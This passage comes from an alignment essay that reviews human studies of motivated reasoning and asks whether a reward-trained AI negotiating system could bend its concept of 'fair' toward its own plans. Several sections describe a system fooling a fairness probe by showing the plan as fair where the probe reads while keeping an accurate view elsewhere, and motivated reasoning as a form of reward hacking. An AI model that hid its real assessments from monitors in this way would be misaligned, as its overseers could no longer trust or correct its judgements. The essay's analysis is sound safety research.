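If people's bias regularly reaches strangers' cases, people are a poor precedent for a system that judges strangers well and distorts a concept only for its own plans. A bias like people's would be easier for designers to detect, because testing the system on strangers' disputes could reveal it. Konow's figures give a rough idea of how well such tests might work. A test on strangers' money would have caught twelve of the seventeen unfair dictators whose decisions fitted the theory and missed the other five. It would also have understated the size of the bias, since the dictators who took too much exceeded an equal share by 23 percentage points for themselves but by only 9 for the stranger.

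The spread of the bias also counts against the capability-entanglement reply. People use fairness to judge nearly everyone they deal with, yet a few dollars and a few minutes were enough to change how some of them treated strangers. Wide use of a concept may even help a distortion in it spread, much as training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on others.

A defender of the reply can point out that the participants lost nothing by misjudging strangers. Konow's dictators earned the same $3 however they divided the strangers' money, and Dunning's students were judging an invented leader. If the negotiating system came to regard 70–30 splits as fair for everyone, training would penalize its wrong forecasts about strangers' disputes. But the system could avoid that penalty by judging strangers correctly again while still favouring its own plans, and the designers' test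 would then not detect the bias.

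## Observation of professionals, workers and survey respondents

Most of the experiments so far paid people small sums to make a kind of judgement they had never made before. A defender of the capability-entanglement reply could say that these people had little practice and little reason to judge well, and that experts who bear the consequences of their judgements would do better. Researchers have therefore looked for the same bias among people who negotiate real salaries, trade mortgages for a living or risk infection at work.

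Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely assign stakes at random. Someone who already thinks teachers deserve more money is more likely to end up running a teachers' union, so the opinion may have come before the stake. Researchers also find it harder to tell whether people mean what they say, because a union leader has good reasons to call a high salary fair whatever they privately think.

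### Which school districts are comparable

Negotiators who set teachers' pay in Pennsylvania look at salaries in comparable districts nearby. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) asked both sides which districts they considered comparable. According to Scientific American, they wrote to school board presidents and teachers' union heads throughout the state. The unions consistently listed districts with high salaries, and the boards listed districts with low ones.

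In their 1997 review, Babcock and Loewenstein put the average gap between the two lists at $711. That was about 2.4% of a teacher's salary, at a time when annual raises averaged less than 5%. They also estimated that a district whose lists differed by $1,000 was about 49% more likely to have a strike than one whose lists agreed.

"Comparable" has no single correct meaning here. One neighbouring district may have the same number of pupils and another the same cost of living. A negotiator can defend either choice, much as Messick and Sentis's participants could defend either equal or proportional pay.

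Both sides in a district choose from the same neighbouring districts, so differences in district wealth cannot explain the gap, though differences between the people still could. For example, a union head may have taken the job because they had always compared their own pay with that of the best-paid teachers in the county.

The evidence that the answers were sincere is a little better. Respondents had little to gain by shading their answers, because nobody's salary depended on the questionnaire, although an experienced negotiator might repeat a prepared position out of habit. The link between differing lists and strikes also suggests that some negotiators believed in their lists, because they would be less likely to risk an expensive strike over a list they didn't believe. But a stubborn negotiator might both draw up a one-sided list and refuse to settle, and a bitter strike might itself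 make the two sides' lists differ more.

Loewenstein told Scientific American that having people write an essay about the other side's point of view did not remove the bias. He recommends using the bias instead, by offering arbitration. If both sides are sure that any neutral person would agree with them, both should be happy to let a neutral person decide. The offer would also be a reasonable test of sincerity, since a negotiator who knows that a demand is unfair has a reason to avoid arbitration.

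### Homes bought by mortgage professionals

What people do with their own money can be better evidence of their beliefs than their answers to a questionnaire. In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known the loans were bad and sold them anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by checking how the bankers bought and sold their own homes. A banker who expected house prices to collapse should have sold property, or at least stopped buying it.

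"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property deals of 400 mid-level managers in securitization, drawn from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006. It compared them with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts did not cover homebuilders, but they worked for similar financial firms and also received bonuses in the boom. The lawyers did not practise property law and were matched to the managers by age and location.

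| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010, compared with keeping the original homes | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers bought more homes and sold fewer at close to the worst possible time. After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues estimated that managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts did in 2005, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The difference between managers and lawyers was about half as large and could be due to chance.

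Bonuses might explain some of the buying. The average income of managers who bought homes rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. But a manager who saw the crash coming would also have known that the bonuses would end, and should have spent less on a home relative to their income. Instead, the managers' homes cost 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it. The managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought in the boom, often after losing their jobs, so they had probably expected their income to last.

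Some managers may have protected themselves in ways the records do not show, such as betting against homebuilders' shares. Cheng and colleagues could not see anyone's full finances, though they note that betting against house prices was difficult and expensive. They also checked the mortgages and found no sign that managers had shifted more of the risk to their lenders.

The bankers seem to have sincerely believed what they got wrong, but that does not show that their reasoning was motivated. Cheng and colleagues accept that even a rational person who had read all the available information might have missed the bubble. People who were already optimistic about housing may also have been more likely to work in the mortgage business. Comparing managers and analysts at the same firms controls for differences between employers, but not for this self-selection.

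Differences among the managers suggest motive more strongly. The 161 who worked on the selling side, issuing the securities, lost 7.2 points through trading their own homes, while the 239 who worked for investors lost 1.6. Sellers had more to gain from believing in the product. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest, such as Lehman Brothers, also did worse than those at the firms that fared best. Selection could also explain these gaps, if the people most optimistic about housing went into selling.

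If the managers had distorted only their professional judgement, they would have relied on an accurate private view when buying a house. Instead, their optimism affected their own savings, as it did for the advisers who took option A for themselves in Chen and Gesche's experiment. This fits poorly with the idea that the distortion is confined to cases that earn a reward. It is also a problem for the capability-entanglement reply, since the managers needed accurate beliefs about house prices for one of the largest purchases of their lives. The best answer for a defender of that reply is that the feedback came late, because optimism was profitable at work and at home during the years when prices rose.

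### Workers called back during the pandemic

*Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) surveyed American workers in May 2020 who were on furlough or working from home and would have to go back to their workplaces. Some were due back within days and others much later, which let the study test whether people's view of the danger from COVID-19 depended on how soon they would face it.

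Compared with other workers, those with an earlier return date thought that going back to the office would add less to their risk of COVID-19 infection and that an infection would harm them less. They also thought staying at home was riskier, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022). The researchers attribute these differences to anxiety, which grows as a danger approaches and which a comforting belief can relieve.

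To deal with selection, Orhun and colleagues admitted only people who said they had "no choice but to return to the workplace". People free to decide would have gone back sooner if they thought the office was safe, so a link between belief and return date would not have been evidence of motivated reasoning. The restriction also helps because these workers, unlike people who chose to return, had no decision to justify. After removing people with invalid postcodes and those who had already tested positive, the researchers had 3,877 respondents.

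The employer's choice of date could still be related to the real risk. Companies in places with few infections may have reopened first, and workers about to return may have just heard about new screens and masks. Either would give workers good reason to think the office was safer. But neither obviously explains why the same workers thought worse of staying at home, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

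No worker's job depended on their answers to the survey by Orhun and colleagues, so workers had little reason to mislead the researchers. Some may have talked themselves into sounding calm without feeling calm. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Orhun and colleagues relied on self-reports. Their survey also compared different workers more than it followed the same workers over time.

The effect was largest among workers aged 60 or over and those with medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous. These workers had the most to lose from a mistake, so they should have been the least biased if the danger of being wrong always kept beliefs accurate. But they had to go to work whatever they believed. An accurate belief could only have made them more careful there, so it was less useful than the danger suggests, while a biased belief greatly relieved their anxiety.

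Other differences between workers are less certain. *Sweet Lemons* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2021), an early version of the research, reported a stronger effect in people who generally disliked risk. According to the university's release a year later, risk aversion made no difference, and neither did gender, education, income or politics.

The survey, like Engelmann and colleagues' experiments with electric shocks, is about a threat that people dread. It strengthens the case that dread distorts human judgement outside the laboratory.

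### Credit for success and blame for failure

Questionnaires about credit and blame have produced far more data than any field study. Typically, people explain why something good or bad happened to them, and researchers rate how far each explanation relies on the person's own lasting qualities. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues combined 266 such studies in 2004. People credited themselves for good events more than they blamed themselves for bad ones, by an average of 0.96 standard deviations. Coalson gives the margin of error as 0.89 to 1.02 in an honours thesis.

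That difference is very large by the standards of psychology. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation of a success would point to the person more strongly than a randomly chosen explanation of a failure about three times in four. Mezulis and colleagues found the pattern in nearly every group, with an effect size of 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression.

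However, the figure measures a difference between two kinds of explanation, and that difference is not necessarily an error. Miller and Ross pointed out in 1975 that people usually try to succeed and expect to. A student who has passed nine exams and fails the tenth has some reason to suspect that the tenth was unusual, because their ability was much the same for all ten. An unbiased friend who knew the student's record might suspect the same.

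To show that the student is biased, researchers would need to know what the friend would say or what really caused the failure. Many questionnaires ask about imaginary events, which have no true cause. The cultural differences could reflect different rules about boasting as well as different beliefs, so they don't settle the question either. The meta-analysis shows how common this style of explanation is, but it provides little evidence about how much of it comes from wanting to look good.

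### Optimism about personal risk

Surveys of personal risk seem to offer a firmer standard, because a whole group cannot have below-average risk. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely to enjoy the good events and less likely to suffer the bad ones.

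Weinstein suspected that people were too optimistic partly because they knew what they were doing to stay healthy or find a good job but forgot that others might be doing the same. In a second study, he had students list what affected their chances, then showed the lists to other students. Reading the lists reduced the second group's optimism but did not eliminate it. Similarly, the disputants in the mock lawsuit came closer together after listing the weaknesses in their own cases.

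In 2011 Harris and Hahn argued that much of this optimism could be an artefact of the method. Suppose a disease strikes 5% of people. One person in ten has a family history of it and a 32% risk, while the other nine each have a 2% risk. Everyone knows their own risk and honestly reports how it compares with the average, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher).

The nine low-risk people are 3 percentage points below the average, and they answer −1. The tenth is 27 points above it, nine times as far, and would have to answer +9 to balance them. The scale stops at +3, so the average answer is (9 × −1 + 3) / 10 = −0.6, and the group looks optimistic although nobody in it has made a mistake.

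Small samples add to the problem. If researchers pick twenty such people at random, there is about a 12% chance that none of them has a family history. All twenty would then truthfully report a below-average risk.

On this account, honest people should also look pessimistic about rare good events, because most of them are less likely than average to experience one. Kruger and Burrus reported something like this in 2004. Their participants thought they were less likely than others to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones, whether the events were good or bad. Wishful thinking would not produce that pattern, but focusing on oneself and ignoring others could.

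Sharot and colleagues instead measured how people revise their beliefs. Participants estimated their own chance of a misfortune such as burglary, learned the average rate, and then estimated their own chance again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher, which looks like a preference for good news.

Shah, Harris and colleagues objected in 2016 that unbiased people can also produce this result. For example, a woman might think the average risk of burglary is 40% and put her own at 20% because her building has a guard. She then learns that the average is 30%. Under the method, this counts as bad news because 30% is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But the average is lower than she thought, so if she still believes her risk is half the average, she should lower her estimate to 15%. A researcher would record her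 as ignoring bad news. In five experiments, Shah and colleagues compared people's revisions with what the evidence justified and found no sign of optimism.

Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the effect survived three robustness tests. They took account of what participants had believed about the average, which deals with cases like the burglary. But Shah and colleagues had also argued that every available test has serious weaknesses, so a result that depends on the choice of correction is unlikely to persuade them. The effect may be real, but it is too contested to be strong evidence in an argument about machines.

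Optimistic respondents also may not mean what they say. The Rotterdam School of Management describes a new analysis of data from 28 studies with 8,826 participants, which concludes that much apparent optimism is a "smokescreen to ward off social disapproval". If this is right, people's actual beliefs might be less biased than their answers suggest.

The statistical objection applies less to Orhun and colleagues' evidence from workers. Workers with early and late return dates answered the same questions, so a cramped scale would affect both groups similarly and could not easily create a difference between them.

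### Whether ability protects

Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system to learn to correct its own motivated reasoning. If ability has this effect in people, those who are better with numbers should be harder to mislead about numerical evidence, even on subjects they care about. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with a problem most people get wrong, about an invented trial of a skin cream.

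| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream seems to work because the largest number in the table is for people who used it and improved. As expected, participants who had scored well on a numerical ability test did much better on this problem. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime in place of the rash. Their answers divided along political lines, and the most numerate participants were the most divided.

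Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively. They accept a first impression they like, but do the calculation when they dislike it, and those who are good enough at arithmetic then find the flaw. On this view, more capable reasoners are better at defending what they want to believe. This would be a reason to doubt that greater capability will keep a learning system's judgement honest.

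The result has not held up well. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four groups of researchers who did not find the effect. In 2017, Kahan and Peters responded to an early report of a failed replication. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand ran a new test that took concerns about the earlier attempts into account. They used a large probability sample, in which researchers select people at random from the population instead of relying on volunteers, and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

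So the claim that ability makes the bias worse is now doubtful. The newer result does not support the opposite claim either, because if ability protected people, the more able should have shown less bias. The mortgage managers' expertise did not protect them, and the professional auditors in Moore and colleagues' study leaned towards whoever had supposedly hired them. But numerical skill is only one kind of ability, and the habit Byrnes has in mind, of noticing a convenient conclusion and checking it again, may be separate from it.

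### Honest disagreement that looks motivated

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made another objection in 2020, which applies even where a political division replicates. People on opposite sides of an issue usually started with different beliefs, and a reasonable person takes earlier beliefs into account when judging new evidence. Participants had no earlier beliefs about the invented skin cream but many about gun control, so the two problems differ in what people already thought as well as in what they wanted.

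Suppose that half of all studies are sound and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are so flawed that they are right only 50% of the time. A new study finds that a handgun ban does not reduce crime. Ann had been 80% sure that such bans work, and Bob had been 80% sure that they don't. Neither has a stake in the answer.

From Ann's point of view, a sound study would reach this result with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a flawed one with probability 0.5. Her estimate of the chance that this study is sound should therefore be

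0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 34%

Bob would expect a sound study to reach the result with probability 0.74, so the same calculation gives him 60%. Both people have read the same pages and reasoned correctly, but they have reached opposite views of the study's quality. To an observer who knows only how they vote, each seems to be protecting their own side.

This excuses a difference in trust, but not a mistake in arithmetic. Kahan and colleagues asked what the figures in the table showed, and that question has a right answer whatever one thinks about guns. Earlier beliefs could still affect who finds it. People are more likely to recheck a sum when the result surprises them, just as a shopper checks a bill that seems too high. Checking only the surprising results biases a person's answers, even if they would have been glad to find their earlier belief wrong.

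The field studies are open to the same objection. A union head who has spent years hearing from teachers who left for better-paid districts may sincerely think those districts are the relevant comparison. A manager who has watched mortgages perform well for a decade has some reason to trust the housing market. The mock lawsuit avoided this problem by assigning sides at random, so it is better evidence about motive than the Pennsylvania survey, though only a few dollars were at stake.

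Researchers sometimes measure people's earlier beliefs and adjust for them, because an unadjusted comparison can count honest disagreement as motivated reasoning and so overstate it. But if a respondent first came to believe in handgun bans because her friends did and she wanted to agree with them, the adjustment also removes an effect of motive, and the result can understate motivated reasoning.

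The designers of the negotiating system would face a similar difficulty. If the fairness readout is higher on average for the system's own plans than for strangers' contracts, training may have distorted the system's concept of fairness, or it may have taught the system to plan fairly, as they intended. The designers couldn't tell which from the averages alone. They would have to present the same contract twice with all its terms spelled out, varying only which party the system represents, and check whether the readout changes.

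## Theories of why a competent judge bends its own case

Designers could show the system the same contract from both sides to learn whether its judgement favours its own side, but this test wouldn't explain why. The cause determines which systems are at risk. If people flatter themselves only to impress others, a system with nobody to impress might judge its own plans soundly. But if the bias comes from learning by reward, any system that learns this way could develop it.

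### The need for a plausible reason

If people accept a welcome conclusion only when they can justify it, as Kunda argued, the bias should stop where their knowledge no longer supports the conclusion. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested this in 1990 by leading some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion is an advantage, and others to believe that introversion is. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was an advantage, but the extraverts still rated themselves much higher than the introverts did. In a related study, people led to see introversion as an advantage were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts.

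Kunda found a similar bias in how people read scientific evidence. In a 1987 experiment, women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article that called it a serious danger to women. Heavy and light drinkers among the men did not differ, although they presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine, so the women's doubts are harder to explain as honest disagreement. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, people who felt threatened by research on caffeine rated its methods as weaker than others did, but could still tell the study's better features from its worse ones.

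A motive may bias judgment just by prompting a one-sided question. Someone who wants to be extraverted may ask "Am I extraverted?", and people tend to answer such questions by looking for examples that fit. Sanitioso found in 1989 that people recalled more extraverted behaviour when asked about extraversion than when asked about introversion. If a one-sided question causes the bias, asking the opposite question should help. Lord and colleagues found that people were fairer to research they disagreed with when asked how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result, but not when told to be unbiased. In the mock lawsuit, too, listing weaknesses helped and a warning about bias did not.

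Kunda admitted that most of the evidence for a biased memory search was indirect and that the case was "by no means ironclad". For a reward-trained system, Kunda's theory predicts distortion mainly where an excuse is available. The negotiating system might come to call a 70–30 split fair if its company had taken most of the risk, but not a 99–1 split between equal partners. The bias should also be larger in a system that reasons at length, because it has more opportunity to find an excuse. However, gradient descent can change the weights behind a verdict without making the verdict seem reasonable to anyone, so the limit Kunda found in people may not apply to a network.

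### What a belief is worth and what it costs

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat beliefs as goods that people value for what they provide. It is pleasant to believe that one is healthy, and confidence can keep someone working on a long project. In their model, a person receives news, acts and feels according to what they believe, and then faces the consequences. Putting bad news out of mind makes the person more comfortable until the consequences arrive, but it leads to worse decisions.

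Suppose that ignoring a warning about a disease spares a person 3 units of distress but causes 20 units of harm if the warning is right. Ignoring it then leaves them better off on average whenever the chance of disease is below 15%. People need not calculate this consciously; they may just avoid the test or forget the symptom.

If beliefs work like this, giving someone a stake should change what they believe. Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2010) paid people to predict a series of events accurately, then gave them random stakes in the outcomes and had them predict again. People often reversed their first prediction when it would now mean a low payoff, whereas a simple tendency to confirm earlier beliefs would have made them repeat it.

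Chew and colleagues (2013) studied how people remember their own test performance. Participants answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later, the researchers showed them those questions and two new ones, along with all the answers, and paid them to recall accurately how they had done. For the new questions, 56% "remembered" answering correctly and only 9% "remembered" answering incorrectly. Some of this may be an honest mistake, because a question looks easy next to its answer. But on the original questions, people were also six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right than to remember a right answer as wrong.

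The evidence that people distort their beliefs less when a false belief would harm them more is weaker. Bénabou and Tirole expect the most distortion where errors do the believer little harm, as in voting, where one person's mistake almost never changes the result. But raising the bonus for accuracy had no detectable effect in most of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. *Mindful Economics* also relies on Kahan's finding that able people rationalize better, which later research has put in doubt.

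The theory may fit the negotiating system better than people, because the designers' formula explicitly rewards a high readout of "fair", while the idea that human brains reward pleasant beliefs is only a hypothesis. The theory predicts that distortion will increase with λ, the weight on fairness, and decrease as partners and courts penalize errors more heavily. Designers who raise λ to make the system fairer would also increase its reward for misjudging fairness.

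### Persuading other people

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes a falsehood doesn't show the signs that can give a liar away, such as sweating or hesitating. Self-deceivers also avoid the effort of maintaining a lie, and they may face less punishment if others discover the truth. In Trivers's theory, the brain stores both the truth and the falsehood but tends to keep the truth unconscious (*Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science*).

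Scientific American's *Living a Lie* cites a 2012 finding by the psychologist Cameron Anderson that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher status. This suggests that overconfidence can be socially useful, but not that it evolved for that purpose. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) came closer to testing the motive. In their experiment, people who expected to compete became overconfident only when it gave them a strategic advantage. Most of the evidence available to von Hippel and Trivers concerned people's beliefs about themselves, and little of it addressed whether self-deception helps people fool others.

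In the alignment proposal, a probe plays the role of the suspicious listener. If training penalizes a system whenever its internal activity reveals an unfair plan, this theory predicts that the system will represent the plan as fair in the activity the probe reads and keep an accurate representation elsewhere. In February 2026, Byrnes described a similar failure, in which an accurate model could survive where the readout doesn't detect it. Training would take the place of natural selection, so the system would not need to intend to deceive.

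Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, extend the social explanation to reasoning in general. They argue that its function is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. Both abilities matter to a species that depends on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation. Someone preparing a case has little use for points against it, so the ability to produce arguments should lead to one-sided reasoning. The same person should be much better at finding flaws in an opponent's case.

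This fits Spamann's classroom, where students leaned towards their assigned side with no money at stake. It suggests that an AI system's bias will appear mainly in the arguments it constructs for its own plans. A second copy with no plan to defend should notice many of the flaws in those arguments. Designers could therefore have one copy propose contracts and another judge them, as long as they did not reward the judge for approving.

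### Self-deception without an audience

The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* disputes the social explanation using everyday examples. Its author, playing the computer game Civilization at 10 pm, justifies not going to bed by reasoning that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter, even though nobody else needs convincing. People also insist that they did nothing wrong when an apology would clearly serve them better. The author accepts that the social theory fits some cases, such as someone who stays too long in an interesting conversation and then has to justify it to a partner who was expecting a lift home.

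A defender of the social theory could reply that a habit which evolved for arguing with others also operates in private. That may be true, but the theory would then be compatible with self-deception in almost any setting, which would make it hard to test. Engelmann and colleagues' experiments support the essay, because the participants had nobody to persuade and lost money by calling threatening patterns safe.

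The essay proposes instead that people have two systems for evaluating plans. The older system favours whatever will feel good soon, and the newer one considers reputation and long-term consequences. The older system tries out thoughts until one gets past the newer system, such as the thought that this turn isn't a natural stopping point. On this view, motivated reasoning is a side effect of long-range planning and was never useful. Humans acquired long-range planning too recently for evolution to have removed the fault.

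One commenter objected that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets even though this brings them no short-term gain, unless the belief itself is pleasant. Another suggested that motivated reasoning resembles reward hacking, and might arise whenever one part of a mind generates proposals and another part scores them. This explanation does not depend on evolutionary history or an audience. It also closely fits the negotiating system, in which one part generates contracts and the fairness readout scores them.

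The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander separates two questions that these theories tend to mix. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, he argues that the need to persuade others may explain why people deceive themselves but not how their brains do it, just as the need to find food explains why animals can see but not how an eye works. He also doubts that evolution could easily fit instructions for self-deception into about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs in cells. Self-deception would be much easier to evolve if it came from learning by reward, which brains already had.

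### Beliefs learn from errors and desires from rewards

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes mainly explains how motivated reasoning happens. He argues that the brain learns its world model by predicting its next sensory input and correcting the errors. Someone who opens an empty wallet stops expecting to find cash in it, however much they want the cash. A separate process learns from reward. It gives each thought a valence, a score for how good or bad the thought seems, and the brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and discard the others.

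Reward therefore changes a person's beliefs only indirectly. Desires control where people look, what they read and what they think about, and this determines the evidence from which the world model learns. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists are violent. He can't just decide to believe it, but he can search for stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His world model will then learn from the stories, and he will sincerely believe it.

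A learning system could make the same mistake without any fault in how it learns. Suppose that 40 of a company's last 100 contracts led to complaints, and the company's negotiating system reviews 90% of the contracts without complaints but only 30% of those with them. It will have studied 54 contracts without complaints and 12 with them, so it will estimate the complaint rate at 18% instead of 40%.

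People can also learn to avoid unwelcome evidence before they see it. Someone who hates doubting a belief discovers over the years that taking good counterarguments seriously leads to doubt, and so becomes reluctant to start reading them.

Byrnes explains the difficulty of criticizing one's own plans by treating the valence of a thought as the sum of the valences of its parts. A person working out how to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind, and its appeal sustains the search, but an engineer looking for flaws in their own design has to keep its failure in mind. If the failure has a valence of −5 and the puzzle of finding the flaw has +2, the thought totals −3, and the engineer is likely to drop it. Organizations sometimes give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want to find one.

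The account also has to explain why people ever face bad news. Byrnes's answer is partly that anxiety, like an itch, can hold a person's attention on a thought whether or not the thought is pleasant. For example, a parent whose child has missed a curfew keeps imagining accidents without wanting any of them to be true. People can also come to value being someone who checks their own plans.

Engelmann and colleagues' results do not fit this theory well, because their anxious participants became worse at recognizing threats. Anxiety may keep people thinking about a danger without helping them interpret the evidence correctly. Selective looking also cannot easily explain the bias in the first experiment, because the patterns appeared only very briefly. If that bias affected what participants saw and not just how they answered, attention to evidence cannot be the full explanation.

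### How liking something changes its category

In Byrnes's account, desires can also affect beliefs by shaping the categories people use. He thinks the brain treats valence as a kind of sense data, like colour or smell, and uses it to group similar things. People rarely call something a "pest" or a "roadblock" unless they dislike it. The word "cult" often works the same way, although checklists for identifying cults don't mention disliking the group. Even someone trying to judge only whether Ahmed is a talented dancer may be influenced by whether they like him, because they also like talent.

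"Fair" is presumably a concept of this kind. If a person feels good about a 70–30 split because it makes them richer, the split becomes more similar in their mind to other things they call fair. They could know all the relevant facts and still reach a biased verdict, which would be a local distortion in how they apply the concept.

The evidence for this part of the account is harder to interpret. In a study that Byrnes discusses, Finucane and colleagues (2000) asked people about the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People tended to rate a technology as either safe and useful or dangerous and useless, especially when they had little time. Reading that a technology had large benefits also tended to lower their estimate of its risks.

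Byrnes suspects that some participants took a question about benefits to mean "Is this good, all things considered?" If so, their answers reflect a misunderstanding as well as a bias. He also argues that liking something in general can be evidence, since a company that makes good mufflers is more likely to make good tires.

A language model does not experience valence while it learns to predict text, so it could not acquire this bias in quite the same way. But it learns from text by people who mix description with approval and disapproval, and it may pick up some of their categories. Reward training later changes the weights that represent those categories, which could distort the categories without involving anything like a feeling.

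### Sympathy and how people avoid it

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses sympathy to show how a good motive can encourage a bad habit of attention. He argues that evolution could build in a reaction to seeing a spider but not directly to knowing that one is nearby. The brain therefore has to generalize the reaction from what it sees to what it believes, or people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes. In the same way, people can feel bad about the suffering of a friend who is far away.

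Helping the friend would relieve this feeling, but so would thinking about something else. People can also cause the other failures of sympathy that Byrnes lists, for example by focusing on a sufferer's deformities rather than their face. He is more puzzled that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that love, anxiety and the wish to seem compassionate help them do so.

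These are Byrnes's interpretations of everyday behaviour, not experimental results. They still point to a risk for designers who penalize the negotiating system whenever it recognizes that a plan would hurt the partner. The system could avoid the penalty by making kinder plans or by putting less effort into predicting how the partner will fare.

People can apply the same concept to themselves and to others without caring equally about both. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes compares eating tofu with watching a friend eat it. Both involve the same knowledge of tofu, but only one fills Byrnes's stomach. A brain has to distinguish the two to predict what will happen, and it can then learn to value one and not the other. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the feeling would fade because the baby gets no hug, even though it would still understand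 what hugs are.

### Brain systems that reward can partly train

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander starts from the fact that people don't learn to stop seeing lions. Seeing a lion is frightening, so a visual system that learned from pleasure and pain might learn to miss lions, with fatal results. He suggests that reward trains the parts of the brain that control behaviour but not those that recognize things.

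Action and belief can't be completely separated, because some actions determine what people find out. Turning to look at a yellowish shape is an action, but it may lead to the belief that a lion is there. Alexander speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar tasks, such as doing taxes, partly in systems that reward can train. If reward completely controlled beliefs about these tasks, people could convince themselves that they had finished their taxes, no matter what letters they received from the tax office. If reward had only 5% control, they might still learn not to check whether they had finished.

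Both Alexander and Byrnes can explain why people avoid evidence. Alexander also allows reward to affect how far people change their minds about a fact they have already seen, whereas in Byrnes's account reward has to act through attention or through the use of valence in forming categories. Experiments that hold attention fixed could help decide between them. The mock lawsuit fits Byrnes's account, because the bias shrank when people looked for weaknesses. Any bias in how people perceived Engelmann's briefly shown patterns would fit Alexander's better.

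Some of Alexander's readers thought reward alone could explain accurate vision, since being eaten is much worse than being frightened. He replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but will not sell until retirement. A green upward arrow feels good and a red downward arrow feels bad, and nothing may correct a misreading for decades. Even so, the investor doesn't start seeing green arrows on bad days.

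One explanation he considers is very close to the capability-entanglement reply. Reward might be able to change vision, but a change large enough to turn a red arrow green would damage the person's sight in other ways. Another commenter suggested that the relevant visual area has its own reward signal, which favours noticing anything scary or exciting. Either mechanism would stop reward from distorting how a person sees an arrow, but neither would do much to stop it from producing the judgement that half an hour won't matter, which can be wrong without making the person worse at anything else.

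A commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments proposed that thoughts get attention according to the probability that they are right multiplied by their value if they are right. When feedback about the probability is poor, the value mostly determines which thoughts get attention. This would explain why people see arrows correctly but still deceive themselves about politics, where feedback is poor.

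### Where brains and language models differ

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* calls the brain's separate updating of beliefs and desires a "huge disanalogy" with language models. In his simplified picture of the brain, a readout of beliefs can affect reward, and reward then changes desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs behind the readout. A language model has no such barrier, so in Alexander's terms, reward can train the whole system.

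Other differences make a model less like a person in ways that sometimes reduce the risk.

| Difference | People | Language models in ordinary training | Effect on the risk of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reward can change | Mainly desires, in Byrnes's account | Any trainable weight that affects the rewarded output | Higher for the model |
| Who chooses the evidence | Largely the person | Developers during pretraining; partly the model when it searches or acts | Lower at first, then closer to the human case |
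| When learning happens | Throughout life | Mostly before release | Later experience can neither correct the weights nor distort them further |
| Why a false belief might pay | Comfort, motivation or persuasion | Whatever the training reward favours | Depends on what the developers reward |

Some of these differences will matter less as models choose more of their own evidence, because they could then avoid unwelcome facts as people do.

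### A model of a narrow exception

The next example is the author's own illustration and does not come from any of these works. It shows when wide use would protect a concept from reward pressure. A learner judges cases using

score = w·x + b·z

where x is the true value, such as how fair a contract is, and z is 1 for the learner's own cases and 0 for everyone else's. An accurate learner has w = 1 and b = 0. Own cases make up 1% of the total, and in both groups x has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2. Training minimizes

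average of (score − x)² − average of z·score

The first term penalizes errors. The second gives the learner a reward of 1 for each unit of score on one of its own cases, whether or not the score is accurate.

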